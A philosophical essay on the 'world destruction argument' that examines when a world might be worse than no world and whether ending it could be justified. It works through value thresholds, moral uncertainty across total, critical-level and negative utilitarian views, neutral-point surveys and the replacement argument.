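# When Is a World Bad Enough to End? Moral Uncertainty and the Setting of Thresholds

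## The question and a worked case

The world destruction argument is a thought experiment about someone who could end all life instantly and painlessly. Philosophers use it to test theories on which the badness of suffering might make that act right. Most have used it as an objection, arguing that a theory with that consequence must be mistaken. But the case is also a problem for people who think several moral theories might be true, because they have to decide what to do when those theories disagree. Some views about value imply that a world could be so bad that no world at all would be better. Others set that threshold elsewhere, or imply that nobody may end a world even when it has passed the threshold.

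The best-known version comes from R. N. Smart's short note *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Smart was arguing against Karl Popper, who had proposed replacing the older utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness with that of the least avoidable suffering. Smart observed that everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, and on Popper's formula the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart assumed that we would all call the act wicked.

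Smart also saw that Popper could partly answer the objection. Popper held separate principles against intolerance and tyranny, and a "benevolent world-exploder", Smart's name for the ruler, might well violate both. Smart replied that anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would let it override those principles. He argued that we resist even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, a reason that wouldn't apply here because no one would be left to suffer after the weapon was used.

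In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who published it in 1955, before Smart, against a theory he himself held. Petersson (2009) sets out the steps in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi*. Hedenius judged acts by their consequences and counted pleasure, friendship, knowledge and beauty as real goods. He also thought that some evils, such as a child being tormented to death, are so bad that no amount of good can make up for them, and that human life contains such evils. He held that you ought to abolish a bad thing if you can do so without making the rest of the universe worse, and he took the universe apart from human beings to be neither good nor bad. It follows that anyone who could kill humanity very quickly ought to do it. The ruler and the weapon appear only in Smart's version, since Hedenius refers to the agent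 simply as "someone".

Hedenius found the conclusion absurd but would not give up the premise that life is more evil than good. In 1955 he replied that judgments about life change from one age to another. Future people may judge it differently, and with as much right, so nobody may act in a way that makes their own judgment final. Petersson reports that by 1982 Hedenius had added a blunter remedy, which was to forbid applying the rule about abolishing bad things to life as a whole, because we could not endure the result. The earlier reply is more interesting because it accepts that the world is bad but denies that any one person has the right to act on that judgment.

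### Value, belief and doubt

*Well-being* is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. It can be positive or negative. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or perhaps other things as well.

An *axiology* is a theory of which states of affairs are better than others, and by how much. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) examines what various axiologies imply about human extinction. He compares possible worlds that share the actual past and differ only in whether humanity survives beyond some date, so past suffering and enjoyment don't affect the comparison. Schopenhauer's remark that the earth would have done better to stay as lifeless as the moon addresses a different question, whether it would have been better if life had never arisen. An axiology also does not fully settle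 how people should act. Two people can agree that one outcome is better than another and still disagree about whether anyone may kill to bring it about.

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain thinks rain somewhat more likely than not. Most discussions of credence deal with uncertainty about facts. The opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, which comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, is a doctor called Jill who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One will very probably bring partial relief. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and one is fatal, and she cannot tell which is which. Jill is uncertain about a fact concerning the drugs, but she has no doubt that a death is worse than a skin complaint.

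*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about what matters or what is right, and it can remain when all the facts are known. You might know everything about how a hen lives and still be unsure how much her suffering counts against the price of eggs. Credences can express this kind of doubt too. A credence of 0.15 in a moral theory means thinking the theory has about a 15% chance of being true. Mogensen assumes that such credences should influence what a person does, and names several philosophers who disagree.

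### Where the line lies, and who can see it

Smart's ruler faces three separate questions, and an answer to one does not supply the others.

Whether this world is worse than no world is a question for axiology. Imagine a world that gets worse by small degrees while everything else stays fixed. The *value threshold* is the point at which it becomes worse than no world.

The *action threshold* is the point at which ending a world would be justified, all things considered. That includes considerations an axiology may leave out, such as the wishes and rights of the people who would die and the chance that the agent has misjudged them. If the right act is always the one with the best outcome, and the agent has made no mistake, the action threshold and the value threshold coincide. On many other views the action threshold lies far beyond the value threshold, and on some, ending a world is never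 justified.

A neighbour or government that has to deal with an agent able to end the world will want to know where the agent has drawn the line, because how they treat the agent depends on where they think the line is. But credences are private, and the agent may have reasons to misreport them, perhaps to look harmless or to look dangerous.

The best-known writers who favour an empty world fall between the two thresholds. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life. He concludes that people should stop having children, but this does not license killing people who already exist. On 17 May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others, and his manifesto cited Benatar's view. Benatar replied in The Philosophical Salon that people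 had misconstrued his words, starting from the principle that one person's freedom stops where it impinges on another's. Lawfare described the bomber's "promortalism" as a fringe ideology related to antinatalism, the view that it is wrong or harmful to bring people into existence. According to The Intercept (2025), the bomber went further than most people who share the ideology, and by his own account he also had mental health problems.

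Knutsson, who finds it appealing to give positive well-being no moral weight, likewise says that in real life we have strong reasons to compromise with people who hold other values, and that these reasons count against killing everyone. Thought experiments about ending the world deliberately leave such reasons out to isolate the judgment about value, so a verdict about an imaginary world cannot serve as advice about the real one.

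### The closed world

In Smart's case, as Mogensen points out, killing every human being does not minimise suffering if other animals go on suffering afterwards. Knutsson adds that creatures capable of suffering might evolve again, and that humans, had they survived, might have helped wild animals. A cleaner case has to rule out all three possibilities.

Suppose a closed world contains 1,000 lives and nothing else that can feel, and nothing else that can feel will ever arise there. One agent could end all the lives, painlessly and with certainty. If the agent does nothing, *s* of the lives will have a value of −100 each and the rest +10 each. Ending the world scores 0. All these figures measure future well-being. The agent knows *s*, so the only uncertainty is moral.

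The units are arbitrary, but zero marks a future that is neither good nor bad for the person who has it. A future at +10 is modestly good, and one at −100 is terrible, ten times as far from zero. To keep the sums simple, the +10 futures contain no suffering and the −100 futures contain no happiness.

The agent divides belief among three views.

The *Total View* gets a credence of 60%. On this view, the value of a world is the sum of its well-being, which here is 10 × (1,000 − *s*) − 100 × *s*, or 10,000 − 110*s*.

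A *critical-level view* gets 25%. On this view, an added life makes the world better only if its well-being is above a certain level, here 6. Each life counts for its well-being minus 6, so a life at +10 contributes 4 and a life at −100 contributes −106. The total is 4,000 − 110*s*. Mogensen explains one attraction of this view. If every life above zero adds value, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones, which many people find hard to accept.

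The closed-world example simplifies the critical-level view by subtracting 6 from every future that continues. Critical-level theories are about *adding* lives. A person who is already alive exists whether or not the world ends, so for that person the 6 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If all 1,000 lives had already begun, a strict critical-level theorist would get the same figures as the Total View.

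*Negative utilitarianism*, the view that only the reduction of suffering or negative well-being counts, gets the remaining 15%. On this view, the good futures contribute nothing, so the value of the world is −100*s*. Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take this view seriously, so 15% is probably generous. The three credences were chosen to give each view enough weight to matter, and none comes from a survey.

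Now let *s* be 50. On the Total View, the 950 good futures contribute 9,500 and the 50 terrible ones subtract 5,000, which leaves +4,500. On the critical-level view, the good futures contribute 3,800 and the terrible ones subtract 5,300, which leaves −1,500. On negative utilitarianism, the total is −5,000. So one view counts in favour of the world and two count against it.

| Lives at −100 (*s*) | Total View | Critical level of 6 | Negative utilitarianism | Credence that the world is worse than nothing |
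|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10,000 | +4,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | +9,890 | +3,890 | −100 | 15% |
| 36 | +6,040 | +40 | −3,600 | 15% |
| 37 | +5,930 | −70 | −3,700 | 40% |
| 50 | +4,500 | −1,500 | −5,000 | 40% |
| 90 | +100 | −5,900 | −9,000 | 40% |
| 91 | −10 | −6,010 | −9,100 | 100% |

The value threshold on each view is the smallest number of terrible lives that makes the sum negative. That is 91 on the Total View, 37 on the critical-level view and 1 on negative utilitarianism. Hedenius's principle would also give 1, if a future at −100 is among the evils that nothing can outweigh, though it still counts the happiness of the other 999.

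In the top row, where there are no terrible lives, the world and its absence are equally good according to negative utilitarianism. On Knutsson's formulation, an act is right if no available alternative leaves less negative well-being, so ending a thousand wholly happy lives would be permissible, though not required. Mogensen mentions a variant that uses positive well-being to break ties, under which the world is better than its absence.

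Even the Total View, the most favourable of the three, has a limit that some readers will find low. When *s* is 91, the other 909 people still have good futures ahead of them, but on the Total View their world is already slightly worse than nothing. As Knutsson argues, a total utilitarian who raises the world-exploder only against negative utilitarians faces a version of the same problem.

Between 1 and 90 the views disagree. The last column shows how much of the agent's belief falls on each side, but not how much is at stake. The 4,500 on the Total View and the 5,000 on negative utilitarianism come from different theories, and nothing so far shows that a unit of one equals a unit of the other, so we do not yet have grounds for adding them.

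The thresholds also depend on the level at which a life adds no value and on how far below that level a life can fall. If the critical level is lowered from 6 to 4, the critical-level view values the world with 50 terrible lives at +500 and so agrees with the Total View that it is better than nothing. If the critical level stays at 6 but each terrible life is set at −200, the threshold on the Total View falls from 91 to 48, and the world with 50 such lives is worse than nothing on all three views.

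## What "worse than nonexistence" means

When someone falls ill, we can compare her condition with the one she was in before and say she is worse off. We can't compare a life with never having existed in this way, because a person who never exists is in no condition.

For people who are already alive, we can compare a longer life with a shorter one. The puzzle arises for people who would otherwise be born later, and if the future is long, they are almost everyone.

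### Better or worse for whom?

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, quote the philosopher John Broome's argument that comparing living with never having lived never makes sense for a person. Suppose it is better for Anna to live than never to have lived. Broome reasons that never having lived would then have been worse for her. But there would have been no Anna for it to be worse for. The same reasoning applies to terrible lives, since nonexistence cannot have been better for someone who would not have been there to benefit.

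In *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, Bykvist agrees with Broome but holds that we can harm people by creating them, in the sense that we create things that are bad for them. We cannot leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been, because nothing has value for a person who doesn't exist, "not even neutral value". On this view, a life of torture is bad for the person who lives it but not worse for her than nonexistence.

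Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think Broome's second step fails. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and the relation can hold only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist whether or not they come about, and Anna exists as long as she is alive. So if Anna is alive, her life can be better for her than nonexistence. Had she never lived, one of the three would have been missing, and nothing would have been better or worse for her. We usually infer that if A is better for someone than B, then B would be worse for her if it came about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that we learned to infer this from cases in which the person exists either way.

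Arrhenius and Rabinowicz still have to explain what "better for Anna" means if it doesn't mean that she has a higher level of well-being. Melinda Roberts proposes giving people who never exist a well-being of zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this nonsensical, since somebody has to exist to have any well-being. They suggest instead that we imagine a guardian angel who cares only about Anna. A life of negative well-being is worse for her than nonexistence if the angel would prefer, for her sake, that she not exist. The test depends heavily on the phrase "for her sake", and they concede that if the phrase only means "as far as one cares about what is better for her", the definition is circular, though they think it could still be informative.

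The dispute matters most to people who think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Suppose we can create either people with excellent lives or the same number of different people with hellish lives, and neither choice affects anyone alive today. If existence can't be better or worse for a person than nonexistence, neither outcome is better for anyone, so on this view neither is better, which is plainly wrong. Most philosophers who have faced the problem have given up the idea that "better" must mean "better for someone".

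Even if a life can be compared with nonexistence, we still need to know how much suffering makes it worse. Benatar holds that any amount does, because the pains of a life are disadvantages compared with never existing, while its pleasures are no advantage. But he allows that a painless life with mild pleasure would be neither a harm nor a benefit. Mogensen argues that this concession undermines Benatar's view. Suppose the mild life has two periods worth +1 each, and another life is worth +5 in the first period and −1 in the second. The second life seems better for the person who lives it. If it is, then it cannot be worse than nonexistence, because the mild life is no worse than nonexistence. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to accept some pain at one time for greater happiness at another.

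### Comparing whole worlds

Broome and Bykvist can both accept that a world full of torture is worse than an empty one, because they can compare the worlds without asking whether either is better for anybody in it. Some philosophers object to this comparison too. Peter Geach held that a thing can be a good pen or a good knife but never simply good, and Judith Jarvis Thomson held that all goodness is goodness in some way, for instance for some person or purpose. Without trying to refute them, Huemer (2008) says in *In Defence of Repugnance* that he clearly understands the question of whether a billion lives barely worth living would be better than a million wonderful ones. That is hardly an argument, but anyone who ranks worlds by their overall value has to assume something like it.

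Let *u*₁, *u*₂, … *u*ₙ be the lifetime well-being of the *n* individuals in a world. On the Total View the value of the world is

V = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

An empty world has no one's well-being to add up, so its value is 0. This avoids Roberts's difficulty because it doesn't require assigning a level of well-being to people who don't exist.

For a critical-level view, we subtract the critical level, *c*, from each life:

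V = (*u*₁ − *c*) + (*u*₂ − *c*) + … + (*u*ₙ − *c*)

If *c* is 0, this is the Total View. If *c* is positive, a life with welfare between 0 and *c* is good for the person who lives it, but adding it makes the world worse.

Both formulas depend on where we put the *zero level*, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. When we compare two populations of the same size, only differences between lives matter, so a mistake about zero doesn't affect the result. When we compare a population with no population, the mistake counts once for every life. In the closed world of 1,000 futures, suppose we have put zero three points too low, so that the good futures are really worth +7 and the terrible ones −103. The sum on the Total View becomes 7,000 − 110*s*, and the threshold falls from 91 terrible lives to 64, although the lives themselves are the same. Raising the critical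 level by three points would have the same effect on the sum, even though it would reflect a disagreement about what makes a world better rather than an error about what is good for a person.

Mogensen points out that if we set a positive critical level high enough to avoid preferring a vast population of barely worthwhile lives, most wild animals probably fall below it, even if their lives are good for them. The world would then be better without nearly all of them. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have proposed a lower critical level for species whose members have less sense of their own past and future. But if the level for ants is 0, a large enough number of ants with lives barely worth living is better than any human population with excellent lives. Many people wanted a critical level in order to avoid this kind of result.

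Broome defends a form of critical-level theory. Frick (2017) explains in *On the survival of humanity* that Broome thinks there is a single neutral level for adding a life but is agnostic about where it lies. So Broome does not claim to know whether the absence of all the worthwhile lives that an early extinction would prevent makes the world better or worse, though he inclines towards worse. He is confident only that the absence of so many lives is unlikely to be neutral.

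### When a world is neither better nor worse than nothing

Many people feel that adding a person with a reasonably good life makes the world neither better nor worse, and that this holds across a range of welfare levels. A *critical-range view* reflects this by replacing the single critical level with a range. One world is better than another only if it ranks higher at every critical level in the range. If the ranking differs between levels, neither world is better, nor are they equally good.

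If the range of critical levels runs from 0 (the Total View) to 6 (the critical-level view in the closed world), that world is better than nothing with 36 or fewer terrible lives, worse with 91 or more, and neither with 37 to 90.

This gap is not a tie. If a world with 60 terrible lives were exactly as good as nothing, a world with 59 would be better than nothing, since it is better than the world with 60. But the world with 59 is in the gap too. Unlike Broome's unsettled level, the gap does not reflect ignorance either. Somebody who doesn't know whether the critical level is 2 or 5 can hope to find out, but on a critical-range view there is no single critical level to find. An agent told to keep any world that is better than nothing and end any world that is worse would therefore have no instruction for worlds in the gap.

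Broome objects that neutral lives of this kind are "greedy", meaning that they can swallow up good or bad changes elsewhere. With 100 terrible lives, the closed world has a value of −1,000 at a critical level of 0 and −7,000 at a critical level of 6, so it is worse than nothing. Adding another 1,000 lives at +3, in the middle of the range, changes the value to +2,000 at the lower level and −10,000 at the upper one, and the world is no longer worse than nothing. Lives that were supposed to make no difference have cancelled a definite negative verdict. Frick replies that the best version of the intuition does not imply that neutral additions leave other verdicts unchanged. That may be right, but it means that one world can be worse than nothing while another with the same terrible lives is not, because of people whose existence is neutral.

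### An argument that some suffering cannot be outweighed

On the Total View, enough good lives can make up for any amount of torture. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives the opposite conclusion from five premises that many people would accept individually. He doesn't endorse the conclusion, but wants to find out what we would have to give up to avoid it. Here, a life is "tortured" if its lifetime well-being is extremely negative, and "lousy" if it is only just not worth living.

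1. Completeness: given any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Separability: adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the verdict.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
5. For any group of good lives and any level below zero, enough lives at that level would make it worse to add both groups than to add neither.

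The first step is to use the fourth premise to show that one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. If it were not, then by completeness it would be at least as good as some number *k* of lousy lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2*k* lousy lives, three would be at least as good as 3*k*, and so on for any number of tortured lives. But the fourth premise rules this out.

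The fifth premise implies that for any group of good lives, however large and happy, adding them along with some number of lousy lives would make things worse. By the first step and separability, replacing all of those lousy lives with one tortured life makes the result worse still. So it is better to add nobody than to add the good lives along with a single tortured one.

This is the *lexical threshold view*, which holds that suffering of a certain depth cannot be outweighed by any amount of well-being enjoyed by others. Hedenius held something close to it. If the suffering in a future at −100 is deep enough, this view too puts the threshold in the closed world at 1. If the suffering has to be worse than that, the view doesn't apply to the closed world, because it covers only lives that bad.

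Defenders of the Total View reject the fourth premise because they hold that 101 lives at −1 are worse than one tortured life at −100. With a critical level of 6, 16 lives at −1 are enough, since each counts as −7 and the tortured life counts as −106. Many people find it repugnant that enough lives barely below zero could be worse than billions of people in constant agony, but Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say they cannot see why. Negative utilitarians who add up suffering must also reject the fourth premise, but they still accept the conclusion because on their view good lives never outweigh anything.

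Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued against transitivity, but Mogensen says he can't take seriously the idea of giving it up. Average utilitarians, who rank populations by average well-being, reject separability. The usual objection to their view, from Derek Parfit, is that whether to have a child should not depend on research in Egyptology, as it would if the well-being of the ancient Egyptians affected the average.

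Completeness is easier to doubt, and anyone who holds a critical-range view already does. But dropping it weakens the argument only slightly, because the other four premises still imply that *some number* of tortured lives can't be outweighed. Mogensen suggests ten billion as a reasonable figure, since the standard example of the fourth premise uses it. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, of whom ten billion would be a minute fraction. One can also reject the fourth premise without accepting its repugnant opposite, by saying that tortured lives and lousy lives can't be ranked against each other. If the fifth premise holds, it then follows that an immediate end to all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, even if everyone else in that future is blissful.

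The remaining premise, the fifth, is false on a version of the Total View that Erik Carlson, Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have worked on. This version gives each life two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for lesser pleasures and pains. The first score takes priority. A life at (1, 0) plus a million lives at (0, −1) sums to (1, −1,000,000), which is better than an empty world at (0, 0). So some lives are good enough to justify any number of lousy ones. Mogensen thinks the verdict on the actual world could depend on this. Most sentient creatures are animals with short lives, and if those lives are slightly bad, together they could easily outweigh human happiness unless the fifth premise is false.

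Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of the lexical threshold view is that it seems to support extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the view only compares terrible lives with good ones, so someone who holds it may also think that killing, violated rights and frustrated wishes are as bad as terrible lives, and may judge the end of the world worse overall. They may also doubt, for the reasons Knutsson gives, that extinction would reduce suffering. The Center also objects that Mogensen never shows why extinction would be bad, especially if it came about because people chose not to have children. Our horror at an empty world might come from an evolved bias towards existence.

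The first objection is right about the logic, as Mogensen partly acknowledges, but an opponent can remove the killing and the uncertainty from the example and ask the same question again. The disagreement then depends on the second objection. Someone who finds nothing wrong with an empty world has no reason to give up any of the five premises.

The same thing happens when they discuss particular cases. In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, and many readers side with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks these readers object to using the child, which is a judgment about wrongdoing. When he imagines the child in a distant country, with the city's happiness no longer depending on her misery, he no longer feels that her suffering outweighs it. The Center replies that her suffering, though horrific, is mild compared with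 the worst suffering possible, and that Mogensen's version requires destroying the city to rescue her. It would be fairer to ask whether to create the city and the child in the first place.

### If no life is above zero

The arithmetic so far assumes that some lives have positive value. Knutsson denies this in *The world destruction argument*. He says nothing has positive value for an individual and no experience has a positive feel. When he calls an afternoon at a spa pleasant, he means it contains less discomfort than usual. His view differs from the negative utilitarianism in the closed world, under which happiness exists but doesn't count. If Knutsson is right, the futures marked +10 were mislabelled, and the best possible future scores 0.

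In an unfinished paper, Knutsson (2022) defends the narrower claim that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. An undisturbed experience is free of boredom, longing, tension, regret, any sense that something ought to be better, and dozens of other feelings. He argues that the number of these disturbances can fully explain why some experiences feel better than others, and he reports finding nothing extra when he examines his own best moments.

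Tim O'Keefe offers a counterexample in which someone who is already warm, full and hydrated eats a delicious chocolate, which surely adds some pleasure. Knutsson answers that a person can be warm and full and still be a little bored or restless, so the chocolate may only have removed a disturbance. This reply is hard to refute, but that is partly because it makes undisturbed experiences so rare that hardly anyone could be sure of having had one to compare. Knutsson says only that the question remains open.

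The Center for Reducing Suffering calls a wider family of views *minimalist*. According to its *Minimalist axiologies* (2024), these views all reject any intrinsic positive value that could counterbalance suffering elsewhere. Knutsson's *How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?* (2016) quotes one of the starkest statements of such a view, by the philosopher Christoph Fehige: "nothing can be better than an empty world". If this is true, even a perfect world could at best equal an empty one.

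### Where people put the line

Once we have defined the zero level, we still need to find out which actual lives fall below it, and one way is to ask people. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gathers eight estimates of the point on a 0 to 10 scale at which well-being turns from negative to positive.

| Question or method | Sample | Average answer |
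|---|---|---|
| At what point is life worse than dying? | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When is life no longer worth living? | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Time trade-off | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Comparing policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| At what level would you prefer being alive to being dead? | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Comparing policies that save people from nonexistence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
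| Where is the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied? | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year? | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The plain average is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. But the answers depend so much on the wording of the question that neither average is very informative. The figures of 1.26 and 5.30 come from a single pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, which warned that its findings were only indicative. People in Britain apparently think a life can be well below the point of neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction and still be worth living.

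The two results from the survey of 1,800 people are the most directly relevant to nonexistence. Jamison and colleagues described some policies as saving people from dying and others as saving them from nonexistence, and the answers differed by only 0.15 points. People may see little difference between the two, or they may have read "nonexistence" as another word for death. The survey's scale also mixed several definitions of well-being. The other questions are mostly about death or continuing to live, so we can learn little from them about whether a life was worth starting.

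Health economists use *time trade-offs*, which ask people how many years in good health they would accept in place of a longer period in a worse condition. Their usual scale sets full health at 1 and being dead at 0, and a condition scores below 0 if people judge it worse than being dead. The UK Treasury's guidance cites the neutral point of 2 from the one time trade-off study in the table. But that study had only 75 respondents, and Dupret and Plant report that the paper is not available anywhere. They recommend that people stop relying on it.

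The choice of neutral point greatly affects the value assigned to extending a life. Dupret and Plant consider someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. If the neutral point is 5, saving that person's life is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 points. If it is 2, saving the same life is worth 150. For someone at 4 out of 10, an extra year of life counts as bad if the neutral point is 5 and good if it is 2.

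More surveys could narrow the range, but they can't settle which theory of well-being is right. If well-being is happiness, the natural neutral point on a happiness scale is the middle, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If well-being is a person's own judgment of their life, Dupret and Plant suggest that each person may get to decide where the neutral point is. The scale also stops at 0. If the neutral point is 2, nobody can report being more than two points below it, however bad their life is, so we can't use these surveys to determine whether a terrible life should count for −10 or −100.

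### Two ratings of a chicken's life

Animals can't answer surveys, so people have to judge for them. Knutsson quotes ratings of American farm animals by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal-welfare expert Sara Shields, on a scale from −10 to 10. They agree fairly closely about egg-laying hens in cages, at −8 and −7. For pigs they give −2 and −5, and for dairy cows 4 and 0. They disagree most about broilers (chickens raised for meat), which Norwood rates at 3 and Shields at −8.

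Norwood explained his method in an email exchange that Knutsson (2013) published. He wrote that the numbers were "little more than judgment calls" and that he tried to rate the average animal. He focused on what the animals feel over their whole lives, so slaughter had little or no effect on the scores. Knutsson objected that a broiler lives for only a month or two, so transport and slaughter take up a much larger share of its life than of a cow's. Norwood answered that he had taken lifespan into account but could not say how much.

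The United States produced nearly 9 billion broilers in 2007. Their lives add about 27 billion points to the world on Norwood's rating and subtract about 72 billion on Shields's. Nobody has shown that a point on this scale equals a point on any scale for human lives, so neither total can be added directly to a total for human lives. But anyone asking whether the actual world is better than nothing has to include these birds, and two people who know a great deal about farm animals disagree about whether the birds' lives are good or bad.

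## From worse than nothing to justified destruction

Suppose Norwood and Shields settled their disagreement about broilers, and everyone who knew the facts agreed that the world, animals included, was worse than no world. That would still be only a judgment about value. To conclude that somebody may end the world, we also need a theory of right action. The simplest is the utilitarian one, that the right act is whichever has the best outcome. Smart invented his ruler to show what this implies if only suffering counts.

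### The argument in steps

The world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism has three premises.

1. If negative utilitarianism is true, an act is right whenever no available alternative would leave less negative well-being.
2. There could be a situation in which someone is able to kill every sentient being painlessly, and in which every alternative would leave more negative well-being.
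3. Killing everyone in that situation would be wrong.

The first two premises imply that if negative utilitarianism is true, the killing would be right. The third is that it would not be right, so negative utilitarianism is false.

The second premise is only that such a situation is possible, and the closed world with a single terrible life is an example. People who reply that new suffering would evolve on an empty Earth are arguing that we are not in that situation, which is consistent with the premise. So a defender of the theory has to reject the third premise or show that rival theories are no better.

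Knutsson takes the second course. He compares negative utilitarianism with traditional utilitarianism, according to which the right act is the one that results in the greatest sum of positive minus negative well-being. (This is the Total View plus the rule that we must always bring about the best outcome.) He collects five cases in which someone could kill everyone.

| Case | What the killing would achieve | Theory on which it is right |
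|---|---|---|
| Elimination | An end to all suffering on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | An end to the last suffering in a paradise, possibly mild and brief | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | No future, where the future would have held more negative than positive well-being | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Earth | New beings in our place, with a total well-being that may be only slightly higher | Traditional |
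| Suboptimal Paradise | New beings in place of people who live in a paradise with no suffering at all, again for a possibly slight gain | Traditional |

The last two are versions of the *replacement argument*. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that it was one of the reasons many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism. According to Knutsson, it has barely appeared in the academic literature since, while philosophers still cite the argument against negative utilitarianism.

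J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, thought a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only if they were as pessimistic as Schopenhauer. Knutsson points out that this is a mistake. Classical utilitarianism can favor destroying the world even if most people alive now are happy, so long as the future total of well-being is negative or happier beings could take their place. The closed world with 91 terrible lives is an example.

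### Killing and replacing

The closed world rules out replacement, but suppose we allow it. With no terrible lives, the 1,000 existing futures add up to 10,000. If the agent could replace them with 1,000 new lives at +11, the total would be 11,000, and a traditional utilitarian would have to kill everyone for a gain of one point per life. A negative utilitarian would be permitted either to replace everyone or to spare them, since neither involves any suffering.

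Now suppose there would be 10,000 newcomers, 500 of them at −100 and the rest at +10. The traditional utilitarian must again kill and replace, because the newcomers' total is +45,000, but the negative utilitarian must not, because replacement would add 50,000 points of suffering to a world that had none. Each theory therefore requires killing everyone in some situations where the other forbids it. A traditional utilitarian might say that their theory has fewer such situations, but Knutsson answers that this means little until someone explains how to count possible situations.

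He also argues that killing for the sake of more happiness is more objectionable than killing to prevent something bad, which people sometimes accept, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. But the animal is better off for its death, and the murderer has made himself a threat. Neither is true of people in a paradise who would otherwise have a few mild pains, so these comparisons do little to justify killing them. The two theories seem to me about equally hard to accept in that case, which is enough for Knutsson's main argument.

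The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly about humanity being replaced by wiser and happier successors, and imagines a night sky in which every star is a blissful robot. Knutsson acknowledges that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind. Tännsjö's image may make successors easier to accept, but it gives nobody a reason to accept being killed to make room for them.

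### Whether it would ever be the best act

Utilitarians have long faced smaller cases of the same kind, such as the doctor who could save five people by killing one patient and using the patient's organs. They often reply that in real life such an act would almost never have the best results. They can give the same reply here, and the reasons for compromising with people who hold other values support it.

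A more exotic version of the reply draws on the view, held by some decision theorists, that your choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents in comparable positions, some with values you would hate. If you decide to kill everyone for the sake of your values, you should expect more of these agents to do the same for theirs. Knutsson thinks this argument and the argument from compromise each help the two kinds of utilitarian equally.

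Carl Shulman, a researcher who does not consider himself a utilitarian, argued in an online exchange with Knutsson that utilitarians should want to commit to not ruining things for people with other moral views. He reasoned that everyone gains more from trade than from conflict. He thought it would be absurdly single-minded not to leave even one of billions of galaxies for the beings who already exist.

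Knutsson asked about a dictator so powerful that he could ignore what everyone else wanted. Shulman replied that even this dictator should wonder whether he was in a simulation built to see how he would behave. But Shulman accepted that we can stipulate such possibilities away, and that a purely utilitarian dictator would then commit atrocities. He argued that this gives everyone else a reason to keep pure utilitarians from gaining such power, and an even stronger reason to keep it from negative utilitarians, who see no intrinsic good in any life, however much the person living it values it. Knutsson objected that the dictator's restraint would depend on speculation about simulations and distant planets, and that this speculation might contain an error or be overturned by a discovery.

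Knutsson's objection is hard to answer as a criticism of utilitarianism. But Shulman was partly arguing about how other people should treat anyone who might act on the theory, and that argument holds whether or not the theory is true.

Another defence, which R. M. Hare developed for the smaller cases, concerns character. People who work out the consequences of each act separately tend to do worse than people with firm habits, so a utilitarian should acquire a settled unwillingness to kill. Knutsson replies that this does not change the standard of right action. If killing everyone would have the best outcome, it is still the right act, and the person of good character fails to do it. He adds that if we should ever stop and calculate, we should do so when this much is at stake, and suggests that it might be best for somebody, perhaps a president, to be prepared to kill everyone in special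 circumstances. This suggestion is doubtful, because a president with that disposition might misjudge the circumstances. But the agent in the closed world knows all the facts, so if the killing is wrong even there, the reason must be something other than its effect on the total.

### An empty world and the act of emptying it

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the resulting state of Being Extinct. Almost everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will. Torres classifies views by what they claim beyond this.

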